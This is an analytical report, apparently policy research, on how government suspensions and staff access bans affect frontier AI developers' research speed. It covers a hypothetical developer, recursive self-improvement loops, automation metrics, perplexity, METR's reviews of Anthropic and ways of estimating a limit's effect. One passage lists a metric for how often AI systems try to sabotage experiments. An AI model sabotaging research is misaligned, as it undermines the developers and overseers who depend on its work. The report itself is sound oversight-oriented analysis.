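Customer data can also help train later models, but outsiders can't tell how much it helps. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of what developers spend on data. Developers can create training material themselves. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a frontier company said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments, or simulated tasks, for training future models. That was far more than he could have made alone. A developer with such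 tools probably loses little training material in a three-week suspension, though it may learn less about how people attack its safeguards.

### Delayed releases and spare chips

A review can delay a release without delaying research. The government's reported request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 did not bar OpenAI's own staff from using the model, so its researchers may have lost no time. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected in this case to "the government picking the customers" but called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea".

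A developer in that position may even have more computing power for research, because it doesn't yet have to serve the new model to the public. That extra computing power is valuable. Todd reported in the spring that the price of computing power had risen 30% in four months, after previously falling by around 30% a year. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

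But a suspension doesn't free all the chips that served the suspended model. The developer still needs chips to serve customers who switch to an older model, and it has to keep some capacity ready for the suspended model's return, which could come at a few days' notice.

Spare chips could still more than make up for the time lost to the staff ban. Suppose Larch normally uses 40,000 chips for research, and the suspension frees another 5,000, an increase of 12.5%. In the original 10-day cycle, staff spend 2 of the 4 days that AI doesn't speed up waiting for experiments. If the extra chips shorten that wait in proportion, it falls to about 1.8 days. Staff who keep the newest model would then finish a cycle in 5.3 days, and the 40% who lost it would finish in 5.8.

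Larch's total output is then about 0.6% higher than before the suspension. Larch would break even with about 4,200 extra chips and lose the full 3.3% with none. The June suspension could therefore have slightly slowed or sped up Anthropic's research, depending on how many chips it freed and whether the researchers could use them in time.

### When lost progress compounds

Half a day of lost work has larger effects later only if each model speeds up the making of the next. If Larch's models gave its researchers no help, every later model might arrive half a day late, but the delay would not grow. If the models do help, the researchers have a slightly weaker assistant at any given date than they would have had, so they make less progress and the next assistant is weaker too.

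Whether this gap grows or shrinks depends on what *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) calls the recursive reproduction number. This is the extra research productivity that a gain in ability brings, divided by the rate at which further gains become harder. A small gap grows over successive development cycles if the number is above 1. If it is below 1, the gap fades, because a developer that is slightly behind still has some easier improvements left to make.

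Suppose Larch falls 1 point behind on some measure of ability, and its research moves fast enough for the gap to multiply by the full ratio in each cycle. After five cycles, the gap is about 2.5 points if the ratio is 1.2, and less than 0.1 points if it is 0.6.

The gap in ability can grow while the delay stays the same. If Larch follows the same path half a day late, it stays half a day late, but half a day of progress adds more ability as progress speeds up. The delay may shrink a little if some of Larch's progress comes from new chips that arrive on schedule regardless of what its researchers have finished.

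Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the loop's strength. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a developer added no more staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their calculation multiplies three numbers:

- The return to research compares growth in the efficiency of training methods with growth in research effort. They estimate that both roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1.
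- The effect of better methods on ability is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- The last number is how much each extra point on the index adds to research productivity, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, so each extra point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

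They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. They got this by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8, since a 9% gain compounded 16 times is about fourfold. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of just under 0.6. On that estimate, any gap in ability that the June order caused would have faded over the following cycles.

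The real figure could be lower, because staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. It could also have risen above the threshold recently, because 9% is an average over more than a year. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers reported a twofold gain with Opus 4.6 in February and a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview soon afterwards. If research productivity really doubled between those models, and they are less than about 4.5 points apart, the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. That would be surprising, because research also depends on chips, so doubling staff productivity should less than double total research productivity.

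The estimate also leaves out the slower loops through revenue and data. A suspension that hurts sales could therefore have longer-lasting effects than the 9% figure suggests, especially if it also discourages investors.

In Burtsev's model, a longer development cycle slows the growth of a gain when the ratio is above 1, but it doesn't change whether the gain grows. A rule that keeps every new model from the developer's researchers for 30 days could lengthen a 120-day cycle to 150 days. At a ratio of 1.2, a gain doubles in about 3.8 cycles, so doubling would take about 570 days instead of 456.

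Developers also learn from one another, through published research, shared software and employees who change jobs. Burtsev shows that a group of developers can pass the threshold together even when none of them would pass it alone. A developer that is the only one facing a limit can make up some of its loss by adopting its rivals' discoveries. If the same limit applied to all of them, they would have fewer discoveries to share.

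### The same developer under a capability restriction

If Larch applied a classifier only to its customers, its own engineers would still finish a cycle in 5.5 days. Most customers would keep paying and sending feedback. The classifier would free few chips for research, and running it would use some chips.

The classifier would affect Larch mainly by taking up the time of the staff who build it and keep it up to date. Anthropic says it will keep refining the stricter classifier from June to reduce false alarms, so this work continues after the launch. A short suspension might take less staff time in total, unless the company has to build a new classifier to get the model back, as was apparently the case with Fable 5.

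A restriction in the model's weights can slow the developer's own research. Suppose Larch trains its newest model not to help with training software, so that rivals can't use it for that work. Larch's staff then use the previous model for 2 of the 6 days of work that AI speeds up. The cycle takes 4 ÷ 4 + 2 ÷ 3 + 4 = 5.67 days, and everyone's output falls by 2.9%.

That is slightly less than the 3.3% Larch loses under the order that bars 40% of its staff. But Larch loses only half a day under the order, which lasts two weeks, and almost 11 days a year under the restriction, which has no end date. Larch can avoid the restriction's delay by keeping an unrestricted version for its own researchers. Under an order like the one in June, it could not give that version to the barred employees.

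## How can a developer's iteration speed be measured?

The calculations for Larch used invented cycle times. Real ones would have to come from a developer's own records. Companies publish figures about the pace of their research, but most of these don't measure how many cycles the company completes.

| Group | Examples | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Staff time, research chips, number of experiments run | Whether the work leads anywhere |
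| Process | Days from an idea to a result | Whether the result is any good |
| Output | Merged code, share of research that AI leads | Whether the next model improves |
| Outcome | Capability gained per month | Why the pace changed, and any small or recent change |

Suppose the Commerce Department bars Larch's foreign staff from the newest model for two weeks. Larch's inputs don't change, since it has as many people and chips as before. Cycles take slightly longer. The amount of merged code may drop a lot if the older model writes less code, while the next model's benchmark score hardly changes. An official could call the order harmless or severe depending on which measure he used.

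### Inputs and process

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes the broadest set of measures, with 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. Several concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. Others describe inputs, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time and how a company divides its computing power.

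The capital share, an input metric, is spending on computing power as a percentage of all AI research spending. It should rise as AI replaces paid researchers, but it also rises when chips get more expensive. If Larch spends $900 million on computing power and $100 million on staff, its capital share is 90%. A 30% rise in the price of computing power raises it to 92%, even if nobody at Larch works differently.

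The share of computing power that a company uses to run AI agents for its own researchers has a similar weakness. An increase in that share, like OpenAI's in the first half of 2026, shows that staff are using the agents heavily, but the agents could be producing a lot of work that nobody needs.

The most direct measure of iteration speed is the time from proposing an experiment to deciding whether to adopt the result. None of the 14 metrics measures this, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to publish it. The closest metric that Chan and colleagues propose is time allocation, which would use software to sort researchers' hours into activities such as coding or reviewing AI's work. This could show where a cycle is delayed, but suitable software doesn't exist yet and would raise privacy concerns.

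Cycle time can mislead too, because AI changes which experiments people run. Suppose Larch runs 100 experiments a month that take 5.5 days each. AI then makes small experiments so easy to run that staff add 200 more a month, which take a day each. The average falls from 5.5 days to 2.5, although the original experiments still take 5.5 days. Larch would have to compare experiments of similar size, or count only those that changed how it trains its next model.

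### Code and completed tasks

Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, argues that the eightfold rise in code means researchers now write much more code per result. He supposes that coding took half of their time before AI and that each result needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even instant coding could then only double the number of results, and the amount of code would also only double. This is Kwa's own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

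The extra code may still be useful. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes presumably helped customers but did little to speed up development of the next model.

Studies of other companies have similar results. He et al. found in July 2026 that the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, rose to 2.09 times its earlier level under a company mandate to use AI. A mandate gives employees a reason to look busy with AI, so some of the rise could come from splitting work into smaller changes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by 30%. At those rates, each release takes about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8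 ÷ 1.3).

OpenAI measures the tasks its agents can finish. In its September post *Research acceleration*, it said it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Task length measures ability, but a more able agent doesn't always shorten the cycle. If Larch's agent finishes a two-day task overnight but nobody reads the result right away, the agent saves less time than it seems to.

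Anthropic gives each new model the same research task, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures measure the speed of the code, so they don't mean that Anthropic does research 52 times as fast.

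Gains are much harder to find in code that experts have already improved. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had six AI models try to speed up a version from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per attempt. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

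METR used the results to calculate an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. For comparison, a very uncertain estimate puts the cost of a 1% improvement by a human at $2,500. A frontier developer's training code is probably more like the speedrun than like Anthropic's unimproved starting code, so the 52-fold figure is a poor guide to the gains a frontier developer could make. Newer models may do better than these six.

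### What employees report

Anthropic also asks its researchers how much AI helps them. The fourfold gain they reported for Mythos Preview was the median answer in a March poll of 130 people, and the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. By the autumn, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls.

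Individuals can become twelve times as fast while the company speeds up much less. In Larch's 10-day cycle, AI speeds up 6 days of work and does not affect the other 4. If AI does those 6 days of work 12 times as fast as a person, the cycle takes 6 ÷ 12 + 4 = 4.5 days, which is only about 2.2 times as fast as without AI.

METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited the survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found that the survey gave little support for it. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions was a problem. METR recommended changing all three. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR added that substantial acceleration could come well before full automation.

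When surveys are used to measure speed, their most serious flaw is coarse answer choices. If a survey asks only whether a model could replace a researcher, for example, every respondent may answer no both before and after the model doubles their pace.

Even a well-designed survey depends on people knowing how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without AI in March 2025, and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR suspects that they had in mind its earlier research, which found gaps between how much people think AI speeds them up and how much it does. That is a reason to trust the lower estimates more, although staff at a safety organisation may also do work that AI helps with less.

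The same respondents expected the multiple to rise from 2 to only 2.5 by March 2027. Anthropic's employees reported a rise from 4 to about 12 within 2026. The two surveys measured different things, output and value, and someone can produce four times as much work without it being worth four times as much.

### Anthropic's index and its twofold test

In September, Anthropic described its R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a flaw in how they rate it could affect the whole series.

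The index measures who does the work, not how long the work takes. If 26% of the time in Larch's cycle goes to tasks that AI could lead, the cycle would be only 1.35 times as fast even if AI did those tasks instantly (1 ÷ 0.74). The index also leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead. Anthropic told METR that this help accounts for most of the current acceleration. A limit on staff access could therefore slow Anthropic considerably without changing the index much.

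Anthropic's separate test of speed is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. In June the company said it had not seen one. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the total might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

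In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A pass-or-fail test hides this uncertainty and lets a company report "not yet" when the evidence supports "about 2". Anthropic would tell readers more by publishing the estimate with its range.

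### Capability gained per month

The slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows how quickly the best models improve. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites an Epoch AI figure of 16.6 points a year. In September, Epoch put the slope at about 14 points a year since September 2024. The two figures differ by almost a fifth, which roughly indicates how much the slope depends on the period and the models included.

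The index tracks the best model from any company, so one developer could slow down without affecting it. Anthropic calculates its own version, which includes unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside study of a developer's speed so far, used that version. METR spent 11 weeks on the study, saw internal benchmark scores and data on training, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

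Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

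This is much better evidence than a count of code, because it measures the models that the research produced. However, Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI before October 2025, so the comparison understates how much faster the company is than it would be without AI. Benchmarks test "well-specified tasks", and progress on judgement or on choosing research problems could be slower.

Benchmarks also can't detect small changes. At 16.6 points a year, Larch would gain about 2.7 points between two models finished 60 days apart. If each score could be off by 1 point, the measured gain could be anything from 0.7 to 4.7 points. The half-day of lost work in the earlier example would reduce Larch's gain by about 0.02 points, which is far too little to measure.

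Chan and colleagues suggest tracking a related measure, the amount of computing power a developer needs to reach a fixed benchmark score. This separates the effect of better methods from the effect of using more chips. Forethought's proposed speed limit relies on the same quantity. Measuring it can be expensive because the developer may have to train extra models of different sizes.

### Perplexity

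In November, OpenAI proposed that developers use perplexity to track progress and set common limits. As a first step, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It applies to a base model, which is what a developer has after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

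log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2 = 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

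OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models that scored below 0.8. A model at 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model.

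*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

That doesn't mean OpenAI completes research cycles seven times as fast. The company attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. A developer could also steepen this line by moving chips from later stages of training to pretraining, without finishing any cycle sooner.

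Perplexity's largest fault as a measure is that it covers only pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports similar scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models are almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that time through training after pretraining and through reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Anyone relying on perplexity would have concluded that the company had made almost no progress.

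Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity doesn't measure. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 and predicted each one's score on the Epoch index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At the same log-perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained overall. If closed models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks the result may not transfer, especially since a cap would push companies to work harder on everything it doesn't cover.

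Comparing companies is also difficult because developers divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-character file into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 1, and another splits it into 200 tokens with a log-perplexity of 1.25. Both predict the file equally well, because the total is 250 for each. Dividing the total by characters instead of tokens fixes this, and Ivanov made a similar correction. But a company that trains more heavily on code will still do better on a code test. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that such differences in training data could explain part of the bend in OpenAI's line. Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference for open models, which weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models.

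Mint's *Explained* lists further weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is unpredictable. Near that minimum, small improvements could correspond to large gains in ability, so progress would appear to slow as it became more important.

OpenAI wants developers to agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A binding limit would give companies a reason to make their scores look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other model.

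### Why release dates mislead

Outsiders usually measure a developer's iteration speed by the time between releases. This is a poor way to judge the effect of a deployment limit, because the limit lengthens that time even if research continues at the same pace.

Suppose Larch finishes a model every 60 days and releases each one immediately. The government then introduces a 30-day wait, starting with the third model.

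| Model | Finished | Released | Days since the last release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 0 | Day 0 | – |
| 2 | Day 60 | Day 60 | 60 |
| 3 | Day 120 | Day 150 | 90 |
| 4 | Day 180 | Day 210 | 60 |
| 5 | Day 240 | Day 270 | 60 |

Larch never slowed down, and the wait still applies, but the interval rises by half and then returns to normal, as if Larch had slowed down and recovered. If the government dropped the wait for model 4, the interval would fall to 30 days and Larch would seem to have tripled its speed.

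Observers could also miss a real slowdown. If the staff ban slowed Larch's research, the company could hide that for a while by releasing models it had already finished. It could also split one improvement into several small releases.

Anthropic's unreleased models show how far public and internal progress can diverge. METR's report covers three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training them in July, in August to September, and in September to October. These models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

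### A small set of measures

A regulator judging a limit on access needs more than one figure, but not all 14 of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. Four records would cover most of what matters.

| Record | Reason to keep it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Days from approving an experiment to deciding on its result, by team and size of experiment | Measures the cycle directly and can change within days | Auditors with access to experiment logs |
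| Research chips in use each week, and what they run | Shows whether a limit freed chips for research | Auditors with scheduling and billing records |
| Scores of every internal model on fixed private tests, with the computing power used to train it | Shows whether faster cycles produce better models | Outside testers who write and keep the tests |
| Dates when each model finished training, reached staff, went to the government and went on sale | Separates a delayed release from delayed research | Auditors, and the government for the handover date |

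The private tests should include both benchmarks and perplexity. Benchmarks capture the effects of later training and reasoning, while perplexity is easy to measure on a new sample of text and still works when a model has nearly perfect benchmark scores. Outside testers should use text written after the model's training data ends, so that the model can't have memorised it.

Staff surveys are a useful supplement because employees may notice a new obstacle before it appears in the logs. Code counts and the Automation Index are less useful because they can help explain a change in cycle time but cannot show that one happened.

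Developers shouldn't be the only ones to check these records, because they have an interest in the result. A company that wants an order lifted benefits from showing a large loss of speed, and one under a speed limit benefits from appearing slow. Experiment logs are harder to distort than survey answers, though a company could still change what it counts as an experiment.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outside checking is practical when a company cooperates. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on an unredacted version of an earlier report and on answers to more than two dozen questions. But Anthropic invited METR, withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and could redact anything from the public version. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that there were redactions and whether its findings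 depended on them.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would help others go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. That is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but a weaker one for withholding the speed itself. OpenAI published its perplexity scores even though they help competitors judge its position.

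A company could publish cycle times as an index, with January set at 100, and give the underlying logs only to auditors. Readers could then see, for example, that research had slowed by 3% in June without learning how the company does its research. For more sensitive records, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly published as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but would be of little use for studying an order that applied to a single company, like the one in June.

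## How can the effect of a limit be separated from everything else?

The effect of a limit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose Larch's staff complete 9,700 research tasks a week while a government order bars some of them from the newest model. If they would otherwise have completed 10,000, the order reduced Larch's output by 300 tasks a week. If a public holiday would have reduced the total to 9,700 anyway, the order had no effect on output. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the order, so an evaluator has to estimate it.

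### Four ways to estimate what would have happened

The simplest way is to extend the trend from before the limit and compare actual output with it. Suppose Larch's staff complete 9,600, 9,800 and 10,000 tasks in the three weeks before a two-week ban, and 10,100 in each week of the ban. Output had been growing by 200 tasks a week, so on that trend Larch would have averaged 10,300 tasks a week during the ban. By this estimate, the ban reduced output by 1.9%, even though average weekly output was 3% higher during the ban than before it.

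A before-and-after design assumes that the trend would have continued without the limit and that nothing else changed at the same time. Both assumptions are weak for an AI developer, because the pace of its work keeps changing and a launch or security incident can take up much of the company's attention for weeks.

A forecast made before the limit can be used as the baseline instead of the trend. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated when Anthropic would list on the stock market, both before and after the June suspension. Its median date moved only from 20 to 15 December 2026, but its estimated chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. The difference is an estimate of the effect on Anthropic's finances, not its research, and its accuracy depends on the forecaster's judgement.

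Difference-in-differences compares the change in the restricted group with the change in a group that the limit doesn't cover. If barred staff go from 10 tasks a week to 8.9, while their colleagues go from 10 to 9.7 because of a holiday, the estimated effect is a loss of 0.8 tasks a week (1.1 − 0.3). The two groups can start at different levels, but the design assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the limit. An evaluator can't prove this, but can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier months.

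Someone without access to a company's internal records can compare the company with similar firms. This assumes that the limit didn't affect those firms, which is unlikely in such a small market. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June could switch to OpenAI, and OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. There are also too few frontier developers for a good test. A common check treats each firm in turn as if it had been restricted and compares the results. With five firms, the restricted one would have the largest drop one time in five by chance.

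It is hard to isolate a single cause for Anthropic's third-quarter results. Revenue was $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz describes this as growth of "only" 45% over three months and a weak quarter relative to OpenAI. He blames Fable's data retention rules, several unpopular Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and he mentions claims of a seasonal dip. Fable 5 returned from its suspension on the first day of that quarter, so the suspension could also have contributed, but revenue figures can't show by how much.

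Assigning access at random requires the fewest assumptions. Larch could draw lots to decide which teams get a new model first and which wait two weeks, so that any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. In a staggered version, every team eventually gets the model, in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Larch would have to avoid giving the model to its keenest teams first, because those teams might have sped up anyway.

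Companies can run trials like this. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) cites a field experiment at two companies in which developers who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed about 26% more tasks. Chan and colleagues propose randomised trials as one of their metrics but warn that they take significantly more effort than surveys or standard tests.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research would be a good opportunity for a trial. If every team waits 14 days, there is no comparison group. If Anthropic instead randomly assigned some teams to wait 14 days and others 28, it could measure how much the extra two weeks slowed their research.

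### Anthropic's staff as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event that happens to divide people into groups, much as a researcher would in a trial. The June order may have done this inside Anthropic. It barred foreign staff from using Mythos 5 between 12 and 26 June, so an evaluator could compare their work with their American colleagues' work. The order came with little warning, so staff had almost no time to rush work through beforehand.

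The comparison works only if the American staff could still use the models, and no published account seems to confirm that they could. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic wrote both that it was disabling the models for customers and that it was removing access "for all users". *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reported that the company had disabled "customer access" and that many of its foreign employees would be unable to use the models. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* likewise mentions only foreign employees among the staff who lost access.

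Some of Anthropic's American staff almost certainly kept access to Fable 5 during the suspension, because Anthropic built and tested a new classifier for it in that time, and someone had to run the model to do that. Anthropic cut off American customers because it couldn't check nationality at short notice. That reason applies less to its own employees, since a US employer has to check their right to work.

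No one appears to have published a comparison of the two groups. Anthropic probably has the data for one, because the figures on merged code it published in June come from its internal records.

An evaluator would also have to classify each employee correctly as barred or exempt. Fortune (2026) described the affected staff as "non-citizen employees", but export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports that one foreign-born co-founder was exempt because he had a green card. Financial Express' *Claude Fable’s Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* lists senior staff who might have lost access, but it relies largely on their origin or nationality, which is a poor guide to legal status. If a quarter of the employees classified as barred had kept access, a true loss of 8.3% would be measured as 6.2%.

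The number of barred staff is not public. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) cites government data showing that Anthropic had 219 approved beneficiaries of the H-1B, a common work visa for specialists, from fiscal year 2021 to 2026. That figure leaves out employees on other visas and those working abroad. It may also include people who have since left the company or become permanent residents.

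### The smallest loss the comparison could detect

People's output varies from week to week, which can hide a small loss. Suppose Larch has 400 barred and 600 unbarred staff, who each normally complete 10 tasks a week. The evaluator calculates how much each person's weekly average changed from before the ban to during it. These changes have a standard deviation of 4 tasks, partly because some people fall ill or get an unusually hard task.

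The standard error measures how far chance typically moves the difference between the two groups:

standard error = 4 × √(1/400 + 1/600) ≈ 0.26 tasks a week

Evaluators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. To meet both standards, the effect must be at least about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false-alarm risk plus 0.84 for power), which here is about 0.72 tasks a week, or 7% of normal output.

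In the earlier calculation for Larch, each person who goes back to the previous model completes 8.3% fewer tasks, or 0.83 fewer a week. The comparison would detect a loss of that size about nine times in ten, but the estimate would be rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 13%.

The smallest detectable loss depends on the size of the groups and on how Larch forms them.

| Barred staff | Unbarred staff | Situation | Standard error (tasks a week) | Smallest detectable loss |
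|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 600 | The original example | 0.26 | 7% |
| 200 | 800 | Larch employs fewer foreign staff | 0.32 | 9% |
| 100 | 150 | Only one department has usable records | 0.52 | 14% |
| 400 | 600 | Larch draws lots for whole teams of ten | 0.36 | 10% |

The last row assumes that people on the same team tend to have good and bad weeks together, with a correlation of 0.1. Ten teammates then provide less information than ten unrelated people, so the standard error rises by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 1.4. Larch may still prefer to draw lots for whole teams, because people with the model and people without it would then be less likely to share work.

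A loss in the company's total output is harder to detect. If 40% of Larch's staff lose 8.3% of their output, the total falls by 3.3%. To detect that fall directly, the evaluator has to compare the company's total with its own past totals. Suppose the weekly total normally has a standard deviation of 5% because of holidays, launches and deadlines that affect everyone. If the evaluator compares the two-week ban with the 12 weeks before it, the standard error is about 3.8% and the smallest detectable loss is about 11%, so the 3.3% loss would probably go unnoticed.

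The evaluator could instead multiply the measured loss per barred person by 40%. This also gives 3.3%, with a much narrower confidence interval of about 1% to 5%. But the estimate is correct only if the ban didn't change the output of the other 600 people.

A limit that removed all AI help would be much easier to detect. Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If that estimate is right, researchers without the agents would produce less than half as much. A comparison with about a dozen people in each group could detect a loss of five tasks in ten.

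### What could distort the comparison

Barred staff can fall back on an older model. In June, Anthropic's foreign staff could still use Opus 4.8, so a comparison would measure how much the newest models add beyond Opus 4.8, not how much AI helps overall. Some people may also have had a better fallback than others. According to Outlook Business, which relays a Bloomberg report, the companies Cisco and Dragos kept Mythos Preview, the April model, after the shutdown. If some of Anthropic's foreign staff also kept it, they may have lost less than the rest. An evaluator would need to know which model each person used each day.

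Help from colleagues can bias the result in either direction. If American engineers lose time helping barred colleagues, output falls in both groups and the ban looks less harmful than it was. If the Americans take over whole tasks instead, their output rises and the ban looks more harmful than it was. Suppose Larch's 400 barred staff complete a total of 332 fewer tasks a week, and the other 600 staff complete half of those. Larch loses 166 tasks a week. But each barred employee completes 0.83 fewer tasks and each of the others completes 0.28 more, so comparing the two groups gives an effect of 1.11 tasks per barred person, or more than 440 for the company.

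The evaluator could reduce this error by comparing teams with many barred members to teams with few, because a task that moves from one teammate to another doesn't change the team's total.

Barred staff may also put off the tasks that need the newest model and catch up when it returns. Suppose each of them completes 0.83 fewer tasks than usual in each week of a two-week ban, then 0.6 more than usual in each of the next two weeks. The loss is 1.66 tasks per person during the ban, but only 0.46 over the full four weeks. The evaluator should keep measuring after the ban ends for at least as long as it lasted. In the June case, that period would include the 4 July holiday and the return of Fable 5, both of which could affect the result.

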